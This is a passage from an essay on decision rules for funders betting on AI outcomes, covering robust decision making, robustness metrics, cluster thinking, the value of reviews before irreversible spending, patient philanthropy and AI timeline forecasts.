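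for every *p* in *P* and every *y*, Σ over *s* of *p*(*s*)*u*(*x*, *s*) ≥ Σ over *s* of *p*(*s*)*u*(*y*, *s*)

Suppose *P* contains the views of three advisers, each of whom gives a different future a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The adviser who expects alignment to be easy values A, B and C at 2, 2.5 and 4. The one who expects it to be hard but solvable values them at 2, 4.75 and 3.5. The pessimist values them at 2, 1.75 and 2.5. Two advisers prefer C and one prefers B, so no bet passes. But all three agree that the sign of every bet is positive, meaning that they expect it to do more good than making no bet.

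### Robust Decision Making

Someone had to choose the three futures and three options in the table. Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the American research organisation RAND, helps people who don't know which ones to include. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They argued that a plan optimised for a best-guess forecast may fail when something surprising happens, so planners should look for near-term actions that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

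The analysts first sort what they know into four groups: uncertainties outside anyone's control, actions the planners could take, measures of success, and relationships that connect the uncertainties and actions to the measures of success. For a funder interested in AI, these might be how hard alignment is, which grants to make, how well the long-run future goes, and how laboratories respond when a rival receives money.

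A computer then combines these into hundreds, thousands or even millions of scenarios. Each scenario pairs a guess about how the world works with a strategy, and the computer calculates how well the strategy does. It plots the results so that planners can see where each strategy succeeds and fails. The planners suggest a promising strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which it does badly. They then change the strategy to deal with those failures and repeat the process. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* uses flood defences to show how a first round of analysis can also suggest options that nobody had considered, such as a new arrangement of walls.

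*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They modeled many different consumers and firms making decisions about energy. They couldn't test all combinations of the model's uncertain inputs, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations that covered the range of plausible futures. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and measured each policy's regret.

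The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if the new technologies either became cheaper at scale or their users learned something from using them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped the odds at which the best policy changed. The combination was better when serious climate damage and an economy with these features were both at least moderately probable. People who disagreed about the exact odds could therefore still agree on a policy. The last step in such a study is to search the full range of inputs again for counterexamples.

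In a demonstration on global sustainable development, Lempert and his colleagues found that no fixed near-term strategy was robust. They had more success with strategies that change as information arrives. For climate policy, *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the reductions from becoming too expensive. A funder could similarly plan to end a campaign for caution if only the careful laboratories were slowing down. Such a plan works less well for a bet on which country leads, because stopping the payments won't undo the lead.

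The method also deals with disagreements about values, since Lempert and colleagues want a strategy to do reasonably well by every party's standards. The two funders who disagreed about companies A and B because they valued a stable but mediocre world differently would each get their own measure of success. If one company's lead looked good on one measure and harmful on the other, the analysts would look for a different plan.

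### Studies in which the measures disagree

Planners who use these methods still have to decide how to measure robustness, and studies of water supply and flooding have found that this decision can change which plan looks best. *What Is Robustness?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2014) points out that existing frameworks offer water planners competing definitions. One decision such planners face is how high the risk of a shortage should be before they restrict demand (Reed and Herman, 2016, slides for *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*).

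*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) classifies the frameworks partly by how they generate plans and sample possible futures. It also compares two measures based on regret with two based on satisficing. The choice of measure could significantly change which plan ranked highest, although the two regret measures tended to give similar results.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) made a larger comparison. In each of three cases, it took every possible pair of plans and counted how often any two measures ranked them the same way. The first case had 72 plans for expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, under 125 scenarios. The second had 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como, Italy, under 28 scenarios, scored separately on preventing floods and supplying farms. The third had 11 plans for protecting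 the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, under 3,000 scenarios.

| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and best possible result | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Minimax regret and equal-odds average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
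| Minimax regret and shortfall from the median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

Maximin and minimax regret agreed 46% of the time for Adelaide, and two unrelated rankings without ties would agree about half the time, but this doesn't mean that the two measures usually favoured opposite plans. Many of the Adelaide plans failed to meet demand in every year of their worst scenario, so they all scored zero under maximin and tied, while the regret measure could still separate them. Maximin therefore offered no way to choose among these plans, even though some did much better than others in less extreme conditions.

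The two measures agreed only 6% of the time about irrigation at Lake Como, which is a real reversal. The shortfall measure adds up how far a policy falls below its own median result in the worse half of scenarios. A policy can therefore score well by being consistent, even if it is consistently poor. The same two measures agreed 97% of the time about floods, on the same lake with the same policies and scenarios. Because agreement depends on the outcome being measured, a funder can't establish it once and then treat the two measures as interchangeable.

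The measures sometimes agree. McPhail and colleagues report that an earlier study by Lempert and Myles Collins got similar results from expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based version of Robust Decision Making. In the table above, minimax regret and a simple average agree at least 89% of the time. Measures are most likely to agree when one plan beats another in nearly every scenario. But the bets on Karnofsky's list often help in one future and harm in another, which is when the choice of measure matters most.

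The researchers suggest choosing a measure by what the decision-maker needs to avoid. A city must not run out of water, so its planners should count the scenarios in which supply meets demand. If they are more worried about building an expensive plant that nobody needs, they should measure regret. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five measures on European energy policy, recommends using several and reporting the average result separately from the spread around it. This is good advice for a funder too, as long as it reports all the results and doesn't pick the measure that favours its preferred bet.

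### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

People who use Robust Decision Making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that gives an acceptable result in the widest range of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as a standard of rationality for cases where trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive. Mogensen and Thorstad examined whether it is a good norm for long-term policy.

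The argument for it starts with a weakness in maximising expected value on a best guess at the probabilities, the approach the philosopher John Broome recommends to people facing climate change. The plan that looks best on that guess may be disastrous on other odds that the evidence doesn't rule out. In the table, a funder who is 60% confident that alignment is hard but solvable, and divides the rest equally, will choose B by a wide margin, even though B is the worst of the three if the pessimistic adviser is right.

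Mogensen and Thorstad think some better-known rules for handling several sets of odds have a related fault: one or two extreme views can determine the choice. One rule permits any bet that is best under at least one set of odds. With the three advisers, it would permit B because one of them ranks it best. The unanimity rule has the opposite problem, since one dissenter can block every bet. Another rule compares only the lowest expected value that any adviser gives each bet, which is 2 for A, 1.75 for B and 2.5 for C. The funder therefore chooses C on the pessimist's figures and ignores everyone else's. Robust satisficing instead counts how many advisers find a bet acceptable.

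But counting futures may bring back the probabilities that the method was supposed to do without. Suppose the threshold is 5. C reaches it only if alignment is easy, and B only if alignment is hard but solvable, so they tie. If an analyst splits the hard-but-solvable future into two, one in which a company solves alignment and another in which a government does, and the payoffs stay the same, B wins two to one, even though the analyst has learned nothing about the world. To say that B succeeds in "more" futures, the funder has to decide how much each future counts, and those weights behave like probabilities.

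The same thing happens when the funder counts probability assignments. Suppose the funder thinks each of the three advisers is equally likely to have the right odds. The chance that alignment is easy is then the average of 50%, 25% and 25%, which is one third. The same is true of the other two futures, so the funder is back to equal odds and could maximise expected value. The statistician Leonard Savage had made this objection to probabilities of probabilities decades earlier.

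Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to this objection, which assumes that one adviser has the right odds and the funder doesn't know which. The philosopher James Joyce argues that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, even a perfect reasoner should often have an imprecise opinion. If so, the whole range of odds is the correct response to the evidence, and a weight attached to part of the range is not the probability that the truth lies in that part.

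They admit that this may not persuade everyone. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. And because exactly one future will happen, the reply doesn't help anyone who counts futures, as most users of the method do.

They also use an analogy to elections to explain why a planner should count acceptable results instead of counting how often each plan is best. They compare each set of odds to a voter. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want only the tax. If each voter names one favourite, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, one with a more generous subsidy, and the 60% split evenly between them, the tax wins with 40%. If voters can instead approve every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version will also approve the other, so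 listing both doesn't hurt the combination. This matters for policy because an analyst can divide any plan into as many versions as they like.

The analogy supports satisficing only if the threshold is fixed. RAND's researchers usually define an acceptable result as one with low regret, and regret depends on which other options are available. If the table also included a bet D that yields 8, 0 and −5, nobody would choose it, because its maximum regret is 10. But D would raise the best payoff in the first future to 8, which would raise B's maximum regret to 7 while C's stayed at 6. The funder who was going to choose B would then have to choose C.

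Lempert and colleagues defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that irrelevant options don't change the choice. They also point out that if a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it. In that case everyone's regret would be zero. A funder worried about AI causing human extinction has the same reason to use a fixed threshold.

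Even a fixed threshold doesn't measure how far a payoff falls below it. In the original table, B and C each reach a threshold of 1 in two futures, so they tie, although B does harm in the third and C does not. They would still tie if B's payoff there were −2,000. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may be better than naming one favourite but worse than some other system that needs no threshold.

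The rule's supporters also cannot point to its record, because planners have used these methods for only a few decades and the decisions in question will play out over much longer periods. So the case for robust satisficing has to depend mainly on whether its principles seem right, as does the case for Karnofsky's standard.

### Beliefs that stay put

The rules above treat a credence of 50% the same way however the funder arrived at it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence about it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

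Suppose two people start with no idea how a coin is biased. One sees it land heads once and tails once, and the other sees 50 of each. By a standard formula, a person who has seen *h* heads in *n* tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Both people therefore give heads a probability of 50%. Now each sees three more heads in a row. The first person's credence rises to 5/7, or 71%, but the second person's rises only to 54/105, or 51%.

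The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of stability resilience. In a simple version, the resilience of a credence in a claim *h* is

1 − max over *e* of |P(*h* if *e*) − P(*h*)|

where *e* runs over the evidence that might arrive. If that evidence is the result of the next three tosses, the first person's credence has a resilience of 0.79 and the second person's 0.99. Joyce connected the two ideas, arguing that the weight of someone's evidence shows up largely in how little their credences move as they learn more.

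Resilience doesn't change the expected value of a bet that a funder must take or refuse today. A ticket that pays $100 on heads has an expected value of $50 to anyone who thinks heads has a 50% chance, however resilient that estimate is. Resilience matters when the funder could learn more before deciding. Keynes was unsure how much evidence people should gather before they act.

A funder can't use resilience as a complete test of diligence, because a stubborn person's beliefs are also very stable. Someone who has already decided that all critics of a plan are ignorant won't change their mind when the critics speak. The formula also includes only the evidence the funder has thought of, so a belief may look secure because the funder has missed the most serious objection.

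An unstable credence isn't necessarily too high, either. If a funder's credences are coherent, the funder should expect the next piece of evidence to leave them unchanged on average. So a funder who is 70% confident in a plan, but expects an honest review to lower that to 60% on average, should already be at 60%.

Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen discuss a similar idea in the philosophy of science, where a model's results are robust if they hold when its assumptions change. Open Philanthropy's team searched its brittle spreadsheet for conclusions that were robust in this sense, holding under different modelling choices. Such conclusions are more credible, but only if the choices differ in ways that matter. Twenty versions of a spreadsheet that all assume laboratories won't react to a rival's funding will share the same error if the laboratories do react.

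### Cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky tried to say how much a fragile argument should count. He used "robustness" to mean roughly the odds that a view would stay stable if he gained more information, perspectives or intelligence. This is close to Skyrms's resilience but broader, because it covers the chance that the whole model is missing something important.

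In what he called sequence thinking, a person uses a single model, breaking a decision into questions, making a best guess at each answer, and accepting whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, works out which choice each one supports, and gives more weight to the perspectives that seem robust. A perspective might be a detailed calculation, the opinion of experts, or the record of similar projects.

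Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. His sequence thinker cuts the estimated value of the vaccines by half and then by half again, to allow for errors and weak management. He cuts the space charity's estimate by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95%, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. The space charity can still come out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, as it easily could be for a claim about the whole future of humanity.

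The cluster thinker limits how much weight the calculation for space colonisation gets. Karnofsky called this "sandboxing". A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

Suppose one model predicts that a campaign will do 1,000 units of good, while expert opinion and past experience suggest that it will do 1 unit of harm. The funder gives the model 5% of the weight and the other two sources 95% between them.

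0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 1 = 49.05

The model's prediction determines the result even though the model has almost no credibility. If the funder caps such predictions at 10 units, the result is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, and the campaign should not go ahead.

One reason for such a limit is that a single wrong step can undermine a long argument. Karnofsky cited the economist Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival. The case depends on ten propositions, and Hanson gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If all ten are at 65%, the chance that they are all true is about 1.3%. If one of them really has a probability of one in 100,000, the chance falls to about one in five million. A missing step distorts the estimate in the same way, and the calculation doesn't show that it is missing. Karnofsky also noted that successful forecasters tend to combine several models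 and to be suspicious when one gives a wildly different answer.

Cluster thinking has drawbacks, some of which Karnofsky acknowledged. It can give "this charity seems better run" as much influence as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which is a bad mistake if the second claim is true. It is also hard to write down, so outsiders may not be able to tell a careful weighing of perspectives from a prejudice. He preferred sequence thinking for generating ideas and discussion, because it exposes assumptions and allows surprising conclusions.

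Another difficulty, especially serious for AI, is that cluster thinkers often demand stronger support for stranger conclusions, which Karnofsky called "regression to normality". One such strange conclusion is that this century will probably see a change as large as the industrial revolution. A funder who had applied the rule strictly in 2014 might have ignored AI until most experts took it seriously, by which time money could no longer do as much.

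The 2014 essay is in one respect more demanding than the 2022 footnote. Karnofsky wrote that he might find no problem in someone's reasoning and still give it little weight. To change his mind, the person had to make the argument less uncertain. A funder could answer every good known objection to a plan and still have only one long, speculative argument in its favour. A cluster thinker would reject that plan even though it meets the negative part of the 2022 standard.

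### Payoffs and judgement

Karnofsky's 2022 standard is about how a funder reached a judgement, whereas formal rules such as maximin and minimax regret assess how well a bet would turn out in each possible future. Someone has to supply those futures and outcomes first, so a funder who uses only a formal rule can apply it perfectly and still miss the main danger if nobody included it among the futures.

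Suppose nobody had mentioned the future in which alignment goes unsolved. With only the first two columns, C dominates A, and the maximin choice changes from A to C. At equal odds, B now has the highest expected value, 5.5 against 5 for C and 2 for A. The funder would choose the one bet that can do harm, and nothing in the calculation would show the danger. Karnofsky's standard guards against this, because the possibility that nobody will solve alignment in time is a known counterargument to helping a company go faster. Robust Decision Making also offers some protection, since its users search for failures and add new futures, but the computer can search only the possibilities that people have allowed it to generate.

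Karnofsky's standard gives no rule for choosing between bets after the funder has considered the objections. Three equally careful funders could read the same criticisms, agree on every number in the original table, and choose A, B and C respectively. Each could claim to have made a robustly good bet, since all three bets have a positive expected value at equal odds. A funder might also meet the standard without noticing that B does harm in one future, if the analysis included only an average.

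An objection can change the estimated payoffs, but a funder still needs a rule for choosing between the bets. Suppose, as the earlier objection claims, that helping a careful company makes its rivals race harder, and that this lowers B's payoff by 2 in every future. B now yields −1, 8 and −4. Its maximum regret rises to 7 while C's falls to 4, so the funder who was minimising regret switches from B to C. But a funder who maximises expected value, and is still 60% confident that alignment is hard but solvable, would narrowly prefer B, which has an expected value of 3.8 against 3.6 for C. The objection also doesn't help anyone choose between A, which always does a little good, and C, which may do three times as much or none at all.

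## When is it worth delaying a large commitment to hear the objections?

If a funder could hear every objection instantly and for free, they should always do so before spending. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. But reviews take time, so the case against waiting depends on what would be lost by delaying.

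### Why free information helps

Here *a* is any of the funder's options, *e* is any finding that a review might produce, and EV(*a* if *e*) is the expected value of *a* once the funder has learned *e*.

value of deciding now = max over *a* of [Σ over *e* of P(*e*) × EV(*a* if *e*)]

value of deciding after the review = Σ over *e* of P(*e*) × [max over *a* of EV(*a* if *e*)]

In the first line, the funder picks one option and keeps it whatever the truth turns out to be. In the second, they can pick a different option for each finding. Because they can still pick the same one every time, the second value can't be smaller than the first. It is larger only if at least one finding would change the decision.

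Good assumed that the person maximises expected value, updates their credences correctly, and doesn't change the facts by looking into them. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls his conclusion false as stated, because it fails when such assumptions do. A funder interested in AI has reason to worry about the last assumption, because asking experts whether to back company A may alert company B, which could speed up before any money has moved.

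*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for some people who hold a range of credences instead of a single one. The earlier $1 billion campaign does 10 units of good if an objection is wrong and 5 units of harm if it is right. A cautious funder, who judges every plan by the lowest expected value in their range, is 70% confident that the objection is wrong and so approves the campaign. Their credence in some unrelated theory of how laboratories behave ranges from 10% to 90%. An adviser offers to tell them whether "the objection is wrong" and the theory are both true or both false, or whether exactly one of them is true. Either answer would replace the funder's 70% with a range from about 21% to 95%. At 21% the campaign's expected harm exceeds its expected good, so the funder would cancel it whatever the adviser said. This looks more like a fault in the cautious rule than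 a reason to avoid advisers, but a funder who uses such a rule should know that a report this uninformative can make them cancel a commitment they would otherwise make.

### What a review is worth

A funder with a single credence of 70% values the campaign at 5.5 units today. After a perfect review, they would go ahead if the objection is wrong and cancel if it is right.

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The review adds 1.5 units, because it removes a 30% chance of doing 5 units of harm. Suppose that waiting for it shrinks all the campaign's effects by a fraction *c*, because part of the opportunity passes. Waiting pays if

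7 × (1 − *c*) > 5.5, which means *c* < 1 − 5.5 ÷ 7 = 0.214

So the funder should wait for a perfect review if the delay costs less than about 21% of the campaign's value.

Real reviewers make mistakes. The table shows how often each combination would occur if they are right 90% or 80% of the time, whatever the correct answer is.

| | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Objection is wrong, reviewers reject it | 63% | 56% |
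| Objection is wrong, reviewers uphold it | 7% | 14% |
| Objection is right, reviewers reject it | 3% | 6% |
| Objection is right, reviewers uphold it | 27% | 24% |

With 90% accuracy, going ahead contributes the following to the expected value in each case:

reviewers reject the objection: 0.63 × 10 + 0.03 × (−5) = 6.15

reviewers uphold it: 0.07 × 10 + 0.27 × (−5) = −0.65

The funder goes ahead in the first case and cancels in the second, so the campaign with a review is worth 6.15. The review justifies a delay only if the delay reduces that value by less than 1 − 5.5 ÷ 6.15, or about 11%.

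With 80% accuracy, the same sums are

reviewers reject the objection: 0.56 × 10 + 0.06 × (−5) = 5.3

reviewers uphold it: 0.14 × 10 + 0.24 × (−5) = 0.2

The reviewers are now wrong too often to outweigh the funder's initial confidence, so going ahead is worth something even when they uphold the objection, and the funder will spend the money either way. The two outcomes of the review add up to 5.3 + 0.2 = 5.5, which is what the campaign was worth without a review, so any delay is a loss.

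The review starts to matter when bad news would make the campaign's expected value negative. If the reviewers are right with probability *r*, that requires

0.7 × (1 − *r*) × 10 − 0.3 × *r* × 5 < 0, which means *r* > 0.82

Adding a second team can make a review useful even if it would be useless alone. Suppose two teams are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, the funder's confidence returns to 70% and the funder goes ahead. If both uphold the objection, going ahead would contribute 0.028 × 10 − 0.192 × 5 = −0.68 units, so the funder cancels and avoids that loss. The campaign is then worth 6.18 units, slightly more than with one review that is right 90% of the time.

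A review that is right 80% of the time is also useful if the funder has another good use for the money. The earlier example supposed that ordinary grants would turn the $1 billion into 3 units of good. The reviewers uphold the objection 38% of the time, and switching to the grants in those cases contributes 0.38 × 3 = 1.14 units, instead of the 0.2 from going ahead anyway. Adding the 5.3 units from the cases where they reject the objection gives a total of 6.44. A funder with a better second choice gains more from hearing that their first choice may be a mistake.

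Funders gain less from a review if they are already confident that the objection is wrong. A funder who is 90% sure values the campaign at 8.5 today and at 9 after a perfect review, so they should wait only if delay would reduce its value by less than about 6%. This is correct if the 90% is justified. But an overconfident funder will also undervalue the review that might have corrected them, and they can't detect this error from the calculation.

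### Spending that cannot be undone

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s when they asked how to decide whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that the chance to learn more about the consequences strengthens the case for postponing development. They used the term "quasi-option value" for the value of keeping the choice open.

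Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out a simple version of the choice between developing land now and waiting. Developing now brings a known benefit *b* in this period, and in the next period either a gain *g* with probability *p* or a loss *h* with probability 1 − *p*. Someone who waits gives up *b* but learns whether to expect the gain or the loss before choosing.

value of developing now = *b* + *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

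value of waiting = *p* × *g*

Developing now is therefore better only if *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, the expected loss that waiting would avoid. For the campaign, that loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, the same as the gain from a perfect review. If the information will arrive in a year, the funder should start now only if a year's delay would permanently lose more than 1.5 units of good.

Arrow and Fisher accepted that irreversible actions can still be right, but argued that analysts who replace an uncertain future with its average will overstate the case for acting today. Fisher (1997) wrote in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of analysts, himself included, had done this.

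A company deciding when to build a factory faces the same choice. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The company discounts future money at 10% a year.

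build now: −800 + 1,100 = $300

wait a year, and build only if the price rises: 0.5 × (1,650 − 800) ÷ 1.1 = $386

Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $86 more, because the company can avoid owning a factory whose widgets sell for only $50. If the factory costs less than $642, the company should build at once, because the first-year revenue it would lose by waiting is worth more than the chance to avoid a mistake. Pindyck's result holds only if the company can't recover its money and can still build later. The OECD lists a third condition, that there is something to learn in the meantime.

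Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed this kind of investment model at length in a 1994 book. Fisher showed that the value of postponing in such a model has the same form as Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. Both equal the average result of choosing the best option after learning, minus the average result of choosing the best option before learning. This is also the difference between the two quantities in Good's theorem.

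The conditions are harder to meet for a bet on AI than for a piece of land. The land will still be there next year, but a funder who waits to bet on AI may find that a government has passed its law, a company has chosen its investors, or transformative AI has arrived. Waiting can therefore be as irreversible as spending. Pindyck made the same exception for a company that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one firm.

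The funder may also be able to launch the campaign today, run a review alongside it, and stop if the objection turns out to be right. Suppose the review is perfect. Stopping early then limits the harm to 1 unit instead of 5.

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.7

Waiting for the review is better than starting now only if the delay loses less than about 4% of the commitment's value, because 1 − 6.7 ÷ 7 = 0.043. This calculation roughly fits a funder who pays inspectors' salaries year by year, but not one who has helped a country gain a lasting lead.

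### When only spending can answer the objection

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the information arrives while the land is untouched. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as when biologists study whether a forest's plants have medical uses while the forest stands. Fisher and Hanemann contrast it with dependent learning, in which people can find out only by acting. For example, an oil company must drill exploratory wells to learn how much oil lies off the California coast.

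A funder can learn more about how hard alignment is by paying researchers, without funding any of the companies racing to build AI. But the funder may not be able to learn how one company will react to a large gift to a rival until the rival receives some money. If so, waiting wastes time and teaches the funder nothing, and a pilot grant is better.

Suppose the funder spends $100 million on a pilot that has a tenth of the full campaign's effects and reveals whether the objection is right. If the objection is wrong, the pilot does 1 unit of good and the rest of the campaign does 9. If it is right, the pilot does 0.5 units of harm and the funder stops.

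0.7 × (1 + 9) + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 6.85

That beats the 5.5 units from launching the whole campaign at once, as long as delay reduces the value of the other nine tenths by less than about 21%. The limit is the same as for the perfect review, even though the pilot does some harm, because the pilot's share of the campaign isn't delayed.

A small pilot may be misleading, though, because rivals who would react strongly to $1 billion might ignore $100 million. If the pilot reveals the harm only half the time, the funder goes ahead with a harmful campaign in 15% of cases and stops in time in another 15%.

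0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × (−5) + 0.15 × (−0.5) = 6.175

The pilot is still worth running only if the delay costs less than 12%. Fisher and Hanemann noted that the economist A. Myrick Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. If people learn more gradually, a medium-sized first step may be better than a tiny one.

Some of the bets on Karnofsky's list can't be tried on a small scale. For example, nobody can give country A a small lead in AI to see what its government would do with a large one. The funder could test parts of the plan, such as whether scholarships keep researchers in the country, but those tests would measure how effective the campaign is, not whether its effects are good or bad.

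### Models of when to give

A funder may also hold money back because it will grow. Patient philanthropy is the idea that a donor should invest now and give much later, when the same gift has become larger. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, analyses what happens when some donors are more patient than others. He starts with a standard result for someone who spends alone. If *r* is the return on investments, δ is the yearly rate at which the spender discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, then

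share of the budget to spend each year = (*r*γ − *r* + δ) ÷ γ

With a 5% return, a discount rate of 1% and γ of 2, the formula gives 3% a year. If γ is only 0.5, meaning that large sums are almost as useful per dollar as small ones, the result is negative, and no plan is best because waiting longer always looks better.

The arrival of AI can change this a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI arrives and makes the remaining money useless. A donor can add that to the discount rate, which becomes 11%. With γ at 2, the answer then rises from 3% to 8%. If the chance is 30% each year, the answer is 18%.

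Trammell then adds a second donor who cares about the same cause but is less patient. In the simplest case, the patient donor spends nothing for a long time, because the impatient donor's gifts already give the cause more money in the early years than the patient donor would have chosen. The impatient donor eventually stops spending. Moving first gives impatient donors an advantage, because they can spend freely today knowing that someone else will provide for the future.

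Trammell shows that the basic pattern can hold even for preventing human extinction, which benefits every later generation. The choice depends on when the money would reduce the risk most. If investments will double by 2033, both donors should prefer to spend now provided that a dollar spent today reduces the risk more than twice as much as a dollar spent in 2033. If it reduces the risk by less than that, the patient donor has a reason to wait. A completely patient donor who thinks the main danger will come before 2033 can therefore still want to spend now.

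Trammell's assumptions limit how well his results apply to Karnofsky's problem. In his model, both donors have fixed budgets that they will eventually spend on the cause, and their investments carry no risk. They also already know how valuable the cause is, so they learn nothing by waiting, and the model can't show whether they should wait to hear objections. It gives a separate reason for delay, which a funder should add to the value of a review.

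Others dispute that reason too. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* imagines a donor with $10 billion who could invest it at 7% for a century and then give $8.68 trillion to poor people. If poor people received the $10 billion now, they could invest it the same way and end up with the same amount, or use it sooner if they needed to. The argument is weaker if recipients would have to spend the money at once. It hardly applies to AI safety, where the aim is to prevent a future harm, not to transfer wealth.

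In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool for estimating how quickly funders should spend their money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing the risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best spending schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

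This is a fairly small gain for such a large change in spending, and the recommended spending rate depends heavily on the model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model in which the best rate stays below 5% a year even if AI arrives soon. Its author admits that the model is wrong but says it may still be right in the ways that matter.

A commenter on Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* was surprised that the heaviest spending always came after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this discredited the model. The result can make sense, because a funder who spends everything by that date has nothing left if AGI comes later. But the funder must also have enough to spend if it comes earlier.

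### How soon AI may arrive

Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their inputs are now out of date. Current forecasts vary widely. In The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic gives about a 30% chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of the first general AI system was October 2032.

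*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of past predictions, in 2047. The institute sets a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

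These forecasts are about different events, and none of them is exactly about transformative AI, but they give a funder a range to work with. Suppose the campaign keeps its full value until AI arrives and has none afterwards, and that the chance of arrival is the same every year. If the median date is *M* years away, the share of value lost by waiting *t* years is

*c* = 1 − 0.5^(*t* ÷ *M*)

The longest wait worth accepting is about 0.35 × *M* years for a perfect review (at the limit of *c* = 21%) and 0.16 × *M* years for one that is right 90% of the time (at the limit of *c* = 11%). The dates from Clark, Metaculus and the institute's experts are roughly two, six and 24 years away.

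| Median date for AI | Chance of arrival within a year | Longest wait for a perfect review | Longest wait for a 90% review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 29% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 years away | 11% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 24 years away | 3% | 8 years | 4 years |

Even on the shortest forecast, the funder should therefore be willing to wait several months to check a $1 billion campaign that faces one serious objection. Only the longest forecast would justify waiting more than about two years. A funder who thinks the shortest and longest forecasts are equally likely has a 16% chance of losing the opportunity within a year, so they should wait a year for a perfect review, but not for one that is 90% reliable.

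The table overstates the value of waiting if the campaign takes years to have any effect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that supporting candidates for junior political offices is more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates need time to reach more influential ones. Building an AI safety community in China also works better with more time. If AI is two years away, such projects may already be too late, and if it is 20 years away, a delay still leaves them less time to work. Forethought thinks detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. It also notes that many projects help in both cases, since researchers who prepare for an early arrival can move on to other problems if AI comes later.

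### The OpenAI Foundation's pace

These questions became practical in March 2026, when Taylor announced that the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. A critic from the effective altruism movement replied that everyone should consider this far too little, whatever they believe about AI. The critic argued that if the law treated the Foundation's shares as an endowment that had to pay out 5% a year, the Foundation would be giving away over $7 billion a year. The critic thought it should spend its promised $25 billion within two years.

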